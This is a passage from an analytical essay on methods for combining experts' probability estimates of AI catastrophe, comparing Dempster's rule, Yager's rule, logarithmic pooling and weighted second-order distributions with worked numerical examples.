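| The rest is certainty of no catastrophe | Logarithmic pooling | 10.6% | 10.6% |
| Each expert is 30% reliable | Dempster | 12% | 50% |
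| Each expert is 30% reliable | Yager | 11% | 55% |
| Each expert is 30% reliable | Logarithmic pooling | 2.7% | 77% |

The same three answers can produce a Belief anywhere from 0.06% to 64%, depending on what the rest of each probability is taken to mean and which rule combines the answers. Asking Lohn's extra questions would settle the meaning but not the choice of rule. Logarithmic pooling is the most defensible of the three rules because AI experts mostly read the same arguments. When no probability is assigned to ignorance, it again gives the geometric mean of odds.

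#### Strongly conflicting sources

Dempster's rule has a well-known problem with conflicting evidence. Sentz and Ferson (2002), in *Combination of Evidence in Dempster-Shafer Theory*, recount an example by the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh. One doctor gives a 99% probability to meningitis and 1% to a brain tumour, while another gives 99% to concussion and 1% to a brain tumour. They agree only on the tumour, where the product of their probabilities is 0.0001, and the rule treats the rest as conflict. It discards the conflict and divides by what is left, so the Belief in a brain tumour becomes 100%, although both doctors thought it very unlikely. *Adaptative combination rule and proportional conflict redistribution rule for information fusion* shows that the result is the same if the doctors say 90% and 10%. In that case, Yager's rule gives the tumour 1% and leaves 99% as ignorance.

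Dempster's rule for combining evidence can make an outcome certain even when every expert considers it very unlikely. Suppose one expert on existential risk gives a 99% probability to extinction and 1% to a future in which humanity survives but permanently loses power, while another gives 99% to a good future and 1% to the loss of power. The rule would make the loss of power certain, because it is the only outcome that both experts consider possible.

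One defence of the rule is that its conclusion follows from the assumptions. If both doctors are completely reliable, each has ruled out the other's main diagnosis, and only the tumour remains. Treating each doctor as 90% reliable lowers the Belief in a tumour from 100% to about 1%, and raises it to about 47% for each of the other two diagnoses. So the rule is dangerous mainly when an analyst trusts the sources too much, but the analyst could not detect that mistake from the rule's output. Researchers still propose replacements, such as the one in *A Novel Method for Pignistic Information Fusion in the View of Z-number* (2025).

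Lohn's brief uses both Dempster's rule and Yager's, and cites Zadeh's work as a source of paradoxical results. Lohn accepts that having several rules with "strange and varied outcomes" is an important shortcoming, and does not recommend any one of them.

New evidence can update Belief and Plausibility if an analyst expresses it as the same three numbers. Suppose an independent study provides 0.2 for catastrophe, 0 against it and 0.8 for ignorance. Under Dempster's rule, with experts who are 30% reliable, Belief would rise from 12% to 22% and Plausibility from 50% to 56%. However, nobody has a record of past cases to show what a strength of 0.2 means. Lohn thinks experts' answers could be less accurate than ordinary probabilities, because analysts have had less practice with them, or more accurate, if reliability is easier to judge than the truth.

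Lohn suggests that high Plausibility values may motivate stronger action on AI. But Plausibility alone can't show policymakers which dangers deserve attention, because an event that nobody has studied has a Plausibility of 100%, however far-fetched it is.

### What the weights add

The table compares what the methods imply for a planner who could buy a safeguard against a loss of 100. For Belief and Plausibility, it uses logarithmic pooling and a reliability of 30%.

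| Method | Result for the three experts | Highest price worth paying |
|---|---|---|
| Experts kept apart | 1%, 10% and 60% | 1, 10 or 60, depending on the expert |
| Range with the cautious rule | 1% to 60% | 60 |
| Belief and Plausibility | 2.7% and 77% | 2.7 or 77, depending on the measure |
| Second-order distribution with equal weights | Mean of 23.7% | 23.7 |

Only two of the methods give a definite price, and getting one from the range means ignoring everyone but the most pessimistic expert. A second-order distribution requires no further answers from the experts, because the analyst supplies the weights. A reader who sees the three spikes can still take the separate estimates or the range from them. Lohn objects that distributions usually assume a particular shape, such as a bell curve. This objection is fair for MTAIR's fitted curves, but with three spikes the analyst has to assume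 only the weights.

Weights also let evidence count for or against an expert. Suppose the three experts gave a 1%, 10% and 60% chance, respectively, that a warning sign would appear by 2030, and it does. None of them thinks the sign affects the risk of catastrophe, so their risk estimates still range from 1% to 60%. But the 60% expert predicted the sign far better than the others. If the weights were equal before, Bayes' theorem raises that expert's weight to 85%, and the average risk rises from 23.7% to 52%.

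Elkin and Wheeler's *Resolving Peer Disagreements Through Imprecise Probabilities* treats this kind of shift as a mistake. In their example, two meteorologists give rain tomorrow a 40% and a 55% chance, and give a biased coin a 20% and a 60% chance of landing heads today. Both think the coin has nothing to do with the weather. But if one averages their complete opinions, heads raises the chance of rain from 47.5% to 51%, because it gives the second meteorologist's opinion more weight. The meteorologists would then have to accept that seeing the coin toss is worth paying for when forecasting the weather, which is absurd. A set of probabilities preserves their agreement that the coin is irrelevant.

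The absurdity comes from assuming that someone who is right about the coin is more likely to be right about the weather. An analyst who doubts that can remove the link between the two questions by giving the meteorologists separate weights for each. For AI, the assumption may be reasonable if the warning sign and the catastrophe depend on the same theory of how AI systems behave. It is much less reasonable if the sign is only a benchmark score.

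The weights can still be criticized as arbitrary, but an analyst can answer this objection by using a range of weights instead of exact ones. Suppose the analyst is confident only that each of the three experts deserves between 20% and 50% of the weight. The weighted average risk is then between 15.5% and 33.2%. This range is also an imprecise probability, but its imprecision comes from the weights, and because these are capped, one extreme expert can no longer set a limit alone. The safeguard is worth buying at a price of 10 under every permitted set of weights, but at a price of 25 it depends on the weights.
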